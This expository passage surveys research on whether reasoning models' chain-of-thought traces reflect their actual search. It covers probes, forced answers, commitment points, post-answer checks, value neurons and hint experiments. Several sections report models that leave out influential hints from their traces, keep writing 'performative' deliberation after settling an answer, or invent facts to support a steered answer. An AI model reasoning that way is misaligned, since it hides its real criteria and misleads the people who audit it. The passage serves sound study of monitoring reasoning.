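The limitation is probably not fundamental. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer, given the record of a search so far, can exactly reproduce the probabilities with which standard search strategies choose their next state. But the proof assumes an idealised form of attention and allows any function to act on each token. It shows that suitable networks exist, though training may not find them.

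How a trace records the search may also matter. When a reasoning model writes "let me try a different approach", it seldom specifies which earlier point it is returning to. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tests whether this matters by training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to search in three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares. One version of the model learned from traces that list each action and the state it leads to. The other learned from the same searches with numbered states, where each line also gives the number of the state the action starts from, which the paper calls a parent pointer.

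After imitating the traces, both versions went through reinforcement learning. A correct run earned 1, minus a small charge for each state it tried. The charge came to about 0.2 for 50 states and could never reach 0.5. Kang and colleagues compared both versions with an external program that always expands the most promising state, according to a language model that sees only the current state, a possible action and the goal. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and, in brackets, the average number of states tried:

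| Search method | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace without pointers | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| Trace with pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |
| External program | 99.8% (8.6) | 100% (17.0) | 99.1% (64.1) |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than a program whose evaluator had no memory, even though the model could see its whole history. Pointers closed the gap in two of the puzzles. In Sokoban, the program had the advantage of a simulator that never makes an illegal move. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model from making illegal moves too, it solved 98.9% and still tried fewer states than the program.

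In many failures, the trace contained a route to the goal, but the model then wrote out a different, incorrect plan, much as R1 once found 448 and answered 1792. The written search clearly didn't determine the answer in these cases. In Sokoban, they made up 71% of the failures without pointers, or about one puzzle in ten. Adding pointers, a small change in notation, roughly halved them to about one puzzle in twenty, which was 45% of a smaller total of failures.

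Two other projects also made the structure of the search explicit. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), transformers had trouble learning depth-first traversal of a tree because they had to recognise when they had visited every branch at a point. Listing the visited branches in the trace removed the difficulty. In *TSLM*, Kim et al. trained a model on complete search trees, including the failures. They report 100% accuracy on the Game of 24, a puzzle similar to Countdown, compared with 17% for a model trained on ordinary sequences.

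Pointers also help an auditor. Software can check each line of a trace if it knows which state the line starts from, which is why Kang and colleagues could block illegal moves only in the version with pointers. The external program helps an auditor more, because its evaluator is a separate part that someone could replace. It lost little accuracy from that separation, though it tried more states. But Kang and colleagues tested one very small model on puzzles with exact rules. A trace about a legal argument has no numbered states, and nobody has shown that pointers would make a large reasoning model act on the deeper lines of its trace.

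### Measuring the search without changing it

Other researchers have extracted trees from traces without intervening on them. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent a trace as a tree of partial solutions, along with a record of the order in which the model visits them and whether each step calculates something, verifies an earlier result or backtracks. From this they measure, among other things, how many distinct solutions a model tries, how far it jumps between them and how much it continues after finding a correct one.

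In one of their examples, three models had to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12. All three answered (3 − 11/11) × 12, so they would get the same accuracy score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the answer directly, Grok 3 Mini Beta did the same and then checked it, and DeepSeek-R1 explored other combinations along the way.

Zeng and colleagues also found that reasoning models do better than ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt mainly because they try a wider variety of solutions, and that their individual attempts are not necessarily more accurate. This fits the four-in-a-row results, where breadth was also important. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever style suited the task, so a model trained on problems that reward exploration explored more during training. But these labels, like those in *ReasoningFlow*, describe only how the text reads. They also contain some errors, since human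 reviewers accepted about 80% of the structures extracted for mathematics problems.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the quality of the search. It uses life-and-death problems from Go, where a player must find the one move (or one of a few) that saves or kills a group of stones. A move works only if it survives the opponent's best reply, so these problems require the kind of lookahead that the four-in-a-row models seemed not to do. Models either chose from four candidate moves or had to find a move on the open board.

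The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, solved 52.0% of the easy problems when given four candidate moves and 27.8% when given none. KataGo, a Go engine that combines search with a neural network, solved 97.0% and 49.0%, and an unguided search program solved 33.0% and 5.0%. All three did much better at recognising the right move than at producing it. Bai and colleagues found that when no candidates were given, the correct move was often missing from the trace or lost among brief checks of other moves.

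Bai and colleagues score search efficiency from 0 to 100. Half of the score depends on how little of the tree the model spends on wrong candidates, and the rest on whether the right candidate comes first and how early it appears. Efficiency followed accuracy more closely than a measure based on trace length did, and they conclude that good search organization helps models succeed. But a model could also score high without searching well. If it picks a move first and fills its trace with arguments for that move, it will look efficient whenever the move is right and wasteful whenever it is wrong. Efficiency and accuracy would then rise together even if the written search contributed nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, such as deleting a branch, and TsuGO doesn't include one.

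### Narrower trees and missing text

If stronger models simply wrote broader searches, their traces might become easier to audit as they improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests otherwise. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared reasoning trees from four recent models on 80 competition mathematics problems. The figures are medians:

| Model | Greatest width | Depth | Nodes |
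|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

Depth here is the number of stages in a solution, so it isn't comparable with plies in a game. Astra goes through about as many stages as the other models but writes far fewer alternatives and revisits fewer earlier points. The mix of activities, such as planning, exploring and verifying, is broadly similar across the four models.

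Luo and colleagues interpret this as a more direct approach to the solution. Astra may propose better ideas and so need to search less. Or it may consider and discard alternatives in its activations, which a network can do when a search is broad but doesn't need much serial depth. Either would produce the same narrow tree, from which an auditor would learn little about rejected options. Luo and colleagues also can't establish that the text they analysed reflects the model's internal reasoning, so the table is better evidence about how Astra writes than about how it searches.

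For most proprietary models, outsiders can't examine the original trace. The developer gives them a summary, which may leave out the intermediate steps that make up a search tree. On TsuGO's easy open-board problems, trees averaged 9.6 nodes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24.7 for Kimi-K2.5, but the available text averaged about 700 tokens for Gemini and about 31,000 for Kimi. Gemini may have searched less, or the summary may have dropped most of its branches. Bai and colleagues therefore exclude length figures from their rankings for models whose original traces are hidden.

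If a summary mentions two options, the model may still have considered others. The summary may also present an orderly comparison when the original reasoning was disorganized, or omit a line of reasoning that the model abandoned for a troubling reason. Someone who has only the summary can't run the deletion test either, because it requires the complete text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Chen and colleagues could run it because some developers publish their models' weights or full traces. They included Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in their analysis, even though its weights are private, because its traces are open.

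Developers can read more of a model's chain of thought than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes internal monitoring that covers full chains of thought. OpenAI could delete branches from Astra's traces and publish how often the answers change. Outside researchers would have to trust the result unless they could repeat the test.

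## Whether the answer is settled before the search is written

Two of the three models tested at four-in-a-row usually kept their move even after experimenters deleted everything written about it. They may have settled on the move before writing about any alternatives. Checking this requires a way to tell what a model would answer at any point in its trace, even if it hasn't written an answer yet.

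### Three ways to look for an early answer

Researchers use probes, forced answers and outside readers.

Researchers train a probe on activations from partway through many traces to predict the answer the model went on to give. If the probe succeeds with activations from the first few words, the network already contained information about the answer at that point. But this doesn't show that the network was using that information, and the probe may be detecting an early guess that the model later drops.

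In forced answering, the experimenter cuts the trace short and has the model answer immediately. If this answer matches the one after the full trace, the text up to the cut was enough to produce it. However, a model that hasn't settled on an answer still has to give one, and it may do some of the remaining work while answering. The method shows the answer the model would give if interrupted, which further reasoning might have changed.

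An outside reader is another language model that reads the trace so far and either names the answer the trace points to or replies that it can't tell. This measures what the text has revealed. The result depends on the reader, because a cautious one will wait for an explicit statement and a capable one may solve the question itself.

An answer decoded early is not always the final one. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In five of the six successful runs that Jo examined, the oracle gave "walk" as the model's answer just before the model recommended driving. The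 oracle said "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so this wasn't just its default reply.

Six runs is a very small sample, and the oracle's accuracy depended on how the question was worded. Jo tested the oracle on activations from 16 runs in which the model was already writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle was right in two runs when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

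### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains harder, graduate-level science questions. The outside reader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combines activations from all the text so far.

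On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the reader needed much more text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The table shows the average difference from the reader's rate:

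| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe were right 90% of the time throughout, while the reader improved steadily from 50% to 90%. The difference over the whole trace would be 0.4, close to R1's figure on MMLU. But if the reader stayed 20 points behind the probe throughout, the difference would be zero, because both would improve at the same rate. R1's 0.012 therefore means that its text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer formed inside the network, though the reader may still have been less accurate than the probe. GPT-OSS still had a sizeable gap on the harder questions.

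On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A network can compare four options in a single pass, so R1 may well have chosen its answer before it began the written comparison. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. After R1 noted in its trace that the question specified Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

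Boppana and colleagues also had the reader label steps where R1 changed course by backtracking, reconsidering or having a sudden realisation. They write in their summary that such steps appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their detailed figures show a weaker link. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. About one step in 50 in these responses was a change of course, compared with one in 22 in the rest. A written change of course is therefore only weak evidence of real uncertainty, since it also occurs when the answer never seems to have been in doubt.

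The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with how many steps were counted and how large a shift was required. An auditor who finds "wait, that's wrong" in a trace can't assume that the model changed its mind at that point.

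### The point where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after $i$ sentences. They place the commitment point at the sentence that raises this confidence most:

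$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Every trace has a largest increase, so the evidence that models commit suddenly is the size of that increase and what follows it. For the smaller GPT-OSS model (20 billion parameters), the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After that increase, in every trace, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no trace and its level with the full trace. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps leave the answer's probability essentially unchanged, even though many of those steps are worded as doubts or as the start of another check.

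Models differed widely in how early they reached their final answer. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

The text before the commitment point looks much more like a search. In many of GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics traces, forced answering revealed one or more confident guesses that were wrong, or at least different from the final answer. Traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without. When the model attempted a problem several times, it usually went through many of the same guesses, which suggests that they are part of how it works on the problem and not just random errors. But a large share of traces went straight from no clear answer to the final one. In those, a reader would find the steps of a derivation but no choice between complete answers.

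Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on either side of the commitment point matters, by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on the 2025 AIME. In one condition they kept only the text up to the commitment point and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace but changed only numbers after that point. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

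| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the point | Changes after the point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The model had no later text to help it recover from the early errors, whereas the later errors came after an intact derivation. The text written after the model commits to an answer almost never changes that answer in its original form, but it can when it contains errors. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of cases, perhaps because some of those numbers were restatements of the answer.

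If the text after the commitment point adds nothing, a model could stop there. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise that point as the model writes, and report that this can cut traces by up to 55%. That figure is the median for Gemma on one set of mathematics problems, where the probe missed the commitment point in a quarter of traces and fired too early in another 16%. For GPT-OSS 20B on the same problems, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. *Reasoning Theater* reports that stopping R1 when a probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy.

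The two projects disagree about what determines how much of a trace comes after the decision. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues emphasise the model family. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence only slightly. Such questions probably account for much of the early confidence on MMLU. The exclusion also makes their result more troubling for anyone who wants to read a trace as a search, because long stretches of inconsequential text remained even where the model had needed to reason.

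These tests work because each question has one short answer. Scalena and colleagues did not study models that use tools or carry out long projects, where there may be no single answer to commit to.

### Answers decoded before the first word

A model might also have its answer before the trace begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five small models that reason step by step when asked but are not reasoning models. The tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each task, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction in activation space:

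$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe measures how closely the activations for a new question point in this direction. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, show how the score varies with the usefulness of the trace:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe score |
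|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility in sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The other models followed the same pattern, with scores of 0.69 to 0.78 on logical deduction. The answer is harder to predict beforehand when the trace helps, which is consistent with the necessity argument.

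Even a high probe score doesn't mean that the answer is settled. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, most models rarely changed their answers, but Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its correct answers about sport, despite a probe score of 0.956. Misleading reasoning had a stronger effect. It changed more than half of every model's correct answers on anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect and the trace made little difference to accuracy.

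Cox and colleagues also added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model then invented facts to support its new answer, in one case claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. This shows that an internal preference can shape the written argument. It is weaker evidence that the preference had settled the answer before the trace began, because the researchers added the direction at every token. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, adding either kind of direction seldom changed the answer.

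Early signals may be more useful for detecting outside influence. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares probes taken before and after the trace on questions that include a hint about the answer. According to Jo's summary, the early probe detected reasoning skewed towards the hint at least as well as a monitor that read the entire trace.

### What written checks change

A trace often continues long after the model has written down an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this later text from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its findings. The paper calls the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

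More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer they had started from, or with another correct version of it. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1. In the larger one, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. At least for complete answers, these results roughly match sceptics' earlier argument that outcome training might teach a model to propose the right candidate first without making it a better judge of candidates.

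Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, judged an early version of R1 more harshly. When R1 checked its work after its first answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. A second model, QwQ, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning without examining why it might have failed. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so the results for R1 and QwQ may not hold for later models.

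DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero drew attention to "aha moments", in which a model suddenly rethinks its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for these moments in more than a million traces, mostly from small models they trained themselves. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. Another language model judged whether each trace switched strategies partway through.

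About 6.3% of the traces switched strategy. In the smallest model, most switches came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a switch, so its overall accuracy figures of 2.6% with a switch and 16.4% without are misleading. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and a switch was still associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the chance of a right answer when traces on the same problem were compared. On crosswords, traces with a switch did better, at 20% against 10%, but the difference was no longer reliable after adjustment for the particular clues. The mathematics result doesn't prove that switching does harm, because a model may change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

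There is little evidence about large models. For R1, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report a rate of at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, and the lower rate would leave too few cases to draw a conclusion.

### Whether a check confirms a real search

A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, and so does a check that doesn't test anything. People who think the chain of thought shows the model's search can therefore reply that most checks change nothing because the search had already found the right answer. If nine in ten first answers are right, a perfect checker would leave nine in ten unchanged.

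*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tries to rule out the possibility that these steps are real checks. It examines 1,704 steps classed as "confabulated" in 314 traces and finds that the model's answer never changed during them. In 90% of these steps, the answer's probability moved by less than 0.001. If the steps were real checks, one would expect at least a few to lead to a revision. But this argument works only if the steps were classed without regard to the answer's probability. If they were classed as confabulated partly because the probability stayed flat, that selection would explain the lack of revisions.

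A better test is what happens after a wrong first answer. Kang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B stop as soon as a detector found its first answer, and compared the results with those of the full trace. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of first-answer errors that continuing removed, after subtracting any right answers it spoiled:

| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full trace | Errors removed |
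|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad problems | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

These shares are probably too high. Stopping early lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points, more than the checks contributed in any model's complete traces, so the detector must have stopped some traces before the model had really answered. Some of the repairs may also have been to formatting, as in R1. Still, the later text does seem to correct some errors. It removes a larger share of them on easy problems than on hard ones, although stopping early lowers the score most on AIME 2025.

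The reply is stronger for earlier checks. *First Try Matters* counts only text after a complete answer, whereas *ReasoningFlow* found that most checks concern a single step and that the resulting corrections tend to be improvements. Scalena and colleagues also found guesses before the commitment point, which fits a search that finishes before the final checks begin.

Models write more before their first answer on AIME problems than on easier ones, and R1's answers to the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond form gradually. But models reflect more after answering an easy problem than a hard one, even though hard problems need more checking. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in backtracking. The models backtracked too little by default on arithmetic with altered rules, where backtracking helped, and too much on questions about capital cities, where it hurt.

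The models can often do better when prompted from outside the trace. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace after that answer, and told the model to look for the cause of the failure and consider other strategies. It then got 43 of them right. This result overstates the method's benefit, because the sample contained no right answers for the prompt to spoil. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the approach more fairly by asking a small model to reconsider all its mathematics answers, right and wrong. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Training can also help. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to judge their own solutions became better at finding and correcting their errors, and solved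 problems with fewer tokens.

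## Where candidates are evaluated and whether the objective can be read

When a model approves its own first answer, it has applied some test to that answer, even if a poor one. That test is the objective of its search. It is harder to find than the goal in the prompt or the reward from training, and people often mistake one of those for the objective.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customer records by date. The developer trained the model by rewarding programs that passed a set of automatic checks. In its trace, the model compares two drafts and keeps one of them:

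| | In this example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Records sorted by date | Anyone with the prompt |
| Reward in training | The program passes the checks | The developer |
| The model's test | The draft resembles programs that used to pass | Possibly nobody |

All three usually favour the same draft. They diverge if, for example, some records have no date and the checks never covered that case. The model may then keep a draft that fails the user, and a reader who assumes the prompt's goal guided the choice will misunderstand why the model kept it.

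### How a model checks a Countdown answer

Because the prompt contained the target, Lee and colleagues had a good idea of where in the network to look for the check on each candidate. Their model has three billion parameters and 576 attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had just written a correct value, 33 of these heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target.

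The model checks a candidate after writing its value and before writing the verdict. For example, after "560 / 20 = 28", it opens a bracket and writes either "this works" or "not 28". Nearly all of the 33 attention heads that can retrieve the target are in the first 22 layers. Later layers contain units that make verdict words more likely, such as "success" or the Chinese words for "failed" and "impossible". In most layers, a probe on the activations could detect with over 90% accuracy whether the model had found a solution.

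To test whether the heads matter, Lee and colleagues took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and approved, and switched off heads whenever it was about to write a verdict. Without the 33 heads, the model rejected its correct solutions nearly every time and kept searching. Lee and colleagues then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights activate the later units. Switching off the top three, all in the same layer, was enough to disable the check. Switching off only the units that signal success made the model less certain, but approval was still its most likely verdict.

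If the three heads fail, the model writes "not 28" after a line that equals 28, and the trace doesn't show why. These heads are only part of the mechanism, and other ways of ranking heads found different small sets that also disabled the check when switched off. Before reinforcement learning, the base model relied on the 33 heads in much the same way, but less on those three. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a check that already existed. In a general reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt the check. With those heads off, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. They see this as a sign of a larger mechanism, but the heads may also have been working again by then, since the experiment switched them off only when a verdict was due.

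The experiments inside the network don't show whether this objective is separable. Switching off heads stops the model from recognizing success, and adding the probe's direction to the activations can make it accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Editing the prompt gives the model a new target, but neither of these interventions does. A more direct experiment would replace the information the heads retrieve with the corresponding information from a prompt whose target is 34, and check whether the model then stops at 34.

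The result is hard to extend to tasks without a stated target. Lee and colleagues call the Countdown check "context-based" and contrast it with "prior-based" checks, which draw on the model's general knowledge. They suspect that both kinds end in similar activations but don't know where the second kind would begin. They found the heads by looking for attention to one particular token, which most requests don't contain. Many real tasks need both kinds of check. A request for a proof includes the theorem, so a model could compare its last line with the prompt, but whether each step is convincing depends on a standard it learned in training.

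### Neurons that predict success

Since behaviour alone can't reveal how a policy scores its unfinished attempts, Xu and colleagues looked inside the network for an estimate of

$$V^{M}(s) = \mathbb{E}_M[\,r \mid s\,],$$

the chance that model $M$, continuing from the text $s$, will end with a right answer ($r = 1$) and not a wrong one ($r = 0$). They trained a probe to estimate this chance from one layer's activations. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that it did about as well with fewer than 1% of them. A "neuron" here is a single number in the list that one layer passes to the next, and the ones that remained are the "value neurons".

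These neurons weakly predict success even before the model writes the first token of its response. Across four models and two sets of problems, their average score at that point was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Question length alone scored 0.62 and was the better predictor for one of the four models, so the early signal may be largely an estimate of how hard the question is. By the end of the response, the neurons' score was mostly above 0.8.

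Xu and colleagues also set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%. The last column shows the effect of zeroing neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most to its output:

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Wanda's choice |
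|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell most on reasoning tasks. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

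Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The neurons they found may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing such neurons could harm a network regardless of what they represent. It is also unclear whether a probe trained on different samples would pick the same neurons. The comparison with factual recall is weakened by a difference in length. A solution to a mathematics problem usually takes many more tokens than a recalled fact, so the same small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause an error.

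A second set of neurons tracks changes in the estimate. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a paragraph, the change is +0.3, and if the paragraph contains a mistake, the change is negative. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change a temporal-difference error. Dopamine cells in the brain appear to signal something similar, so Xu and colleagues call these "dopamine neurons". They had a program generate four versions of each next paragraph and keep the one that a probe on these neurons rated highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random.

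The researchers built the separate evaluator in this arrangement. Their program generated the candidates, read the neurons and chose between them. A model writing a trace on its own may encode the same estimate without using it to choose between approaches.

Even if the model uses the estimate, a prediction of success is not a separable objective, because the value $V^{M}(s)$ depends on both the model's ability and what counts as success. If a model gets better at algebra, its value for an algebra question might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 while its goal stays the same. A reader also can't learn from the number what counts as success. Xu and colleagues supplied that definition when they labelled answers right or wrong to train the probe.

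Deleting an evaluator is also different from replacing it, which a programmer can do in a chess engine. With the value neurons in layer 5 set to zero, the model solved 1.2% of the problems, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing a different goal.

### Criteria that the trace leaves out

Hint experiments test whether the objective can be read from the trace. The experimenter introduces a known influence and checks whether it appears there. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, it probably gave some weight to agreeing with the professor, and an accurate trace should include this.

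*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models acknowledge in their chain of thought that they used a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives that paper's overall acknowledgment rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not a sign that the model has mentioned the hint.

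Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure.

The two experiments used different prompts, different versions of the model, and different criteria for what counts as an acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces without such phrases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, applying a stricter test, judged that 69.7% of the traces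 treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For R1, the phrase search and panel together found acknowledgments in 94.8% of traces.

The disagreement depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Source of the hinted answer | Phrases and panel | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
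| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Leaked or unauthorized information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that a professor suggested B, analyses the question and says it also arrives at B. The first method counts this as an acknowledgment because the trace mentions the professor, but the stricter judge doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for its answer. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under one method and seventh under the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

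Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how the model chose its answer. Every trace in the sample ended in a switch to the hinted answer, so a claim to have reached that answer independently is doubtful. A mention of the hint is still a useful warning because it shows the reader which influence to investigate. But the stricter figures come from a single language model, and Young had no human labels to compare them with. A few answers may also have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

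Readers who see only the final answer do much worse. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the trace and the answer separately for keywords about the hint in 10,506 cases. The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained a keyword, though most of its traces did.

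Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases. But it can also produce false matches, because the keyword list includes everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long trace may well contain for other reasons. The gap between traces and answers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### How an unwritten criterion steers the text

Something can influence a model's answer through its trace without being mentioned there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a hint about a professor's opinion made a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, attached each partial trace to the same question without the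 hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though they had removed the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and reconsider. Across their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

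These traces influence the answer, so they would pass a test of whether the choice depends on the text. But an auditor who read one would still not learn the criterion, because each sentence may be reasonable on its own and the bias lies in which sentences the model included or left out.

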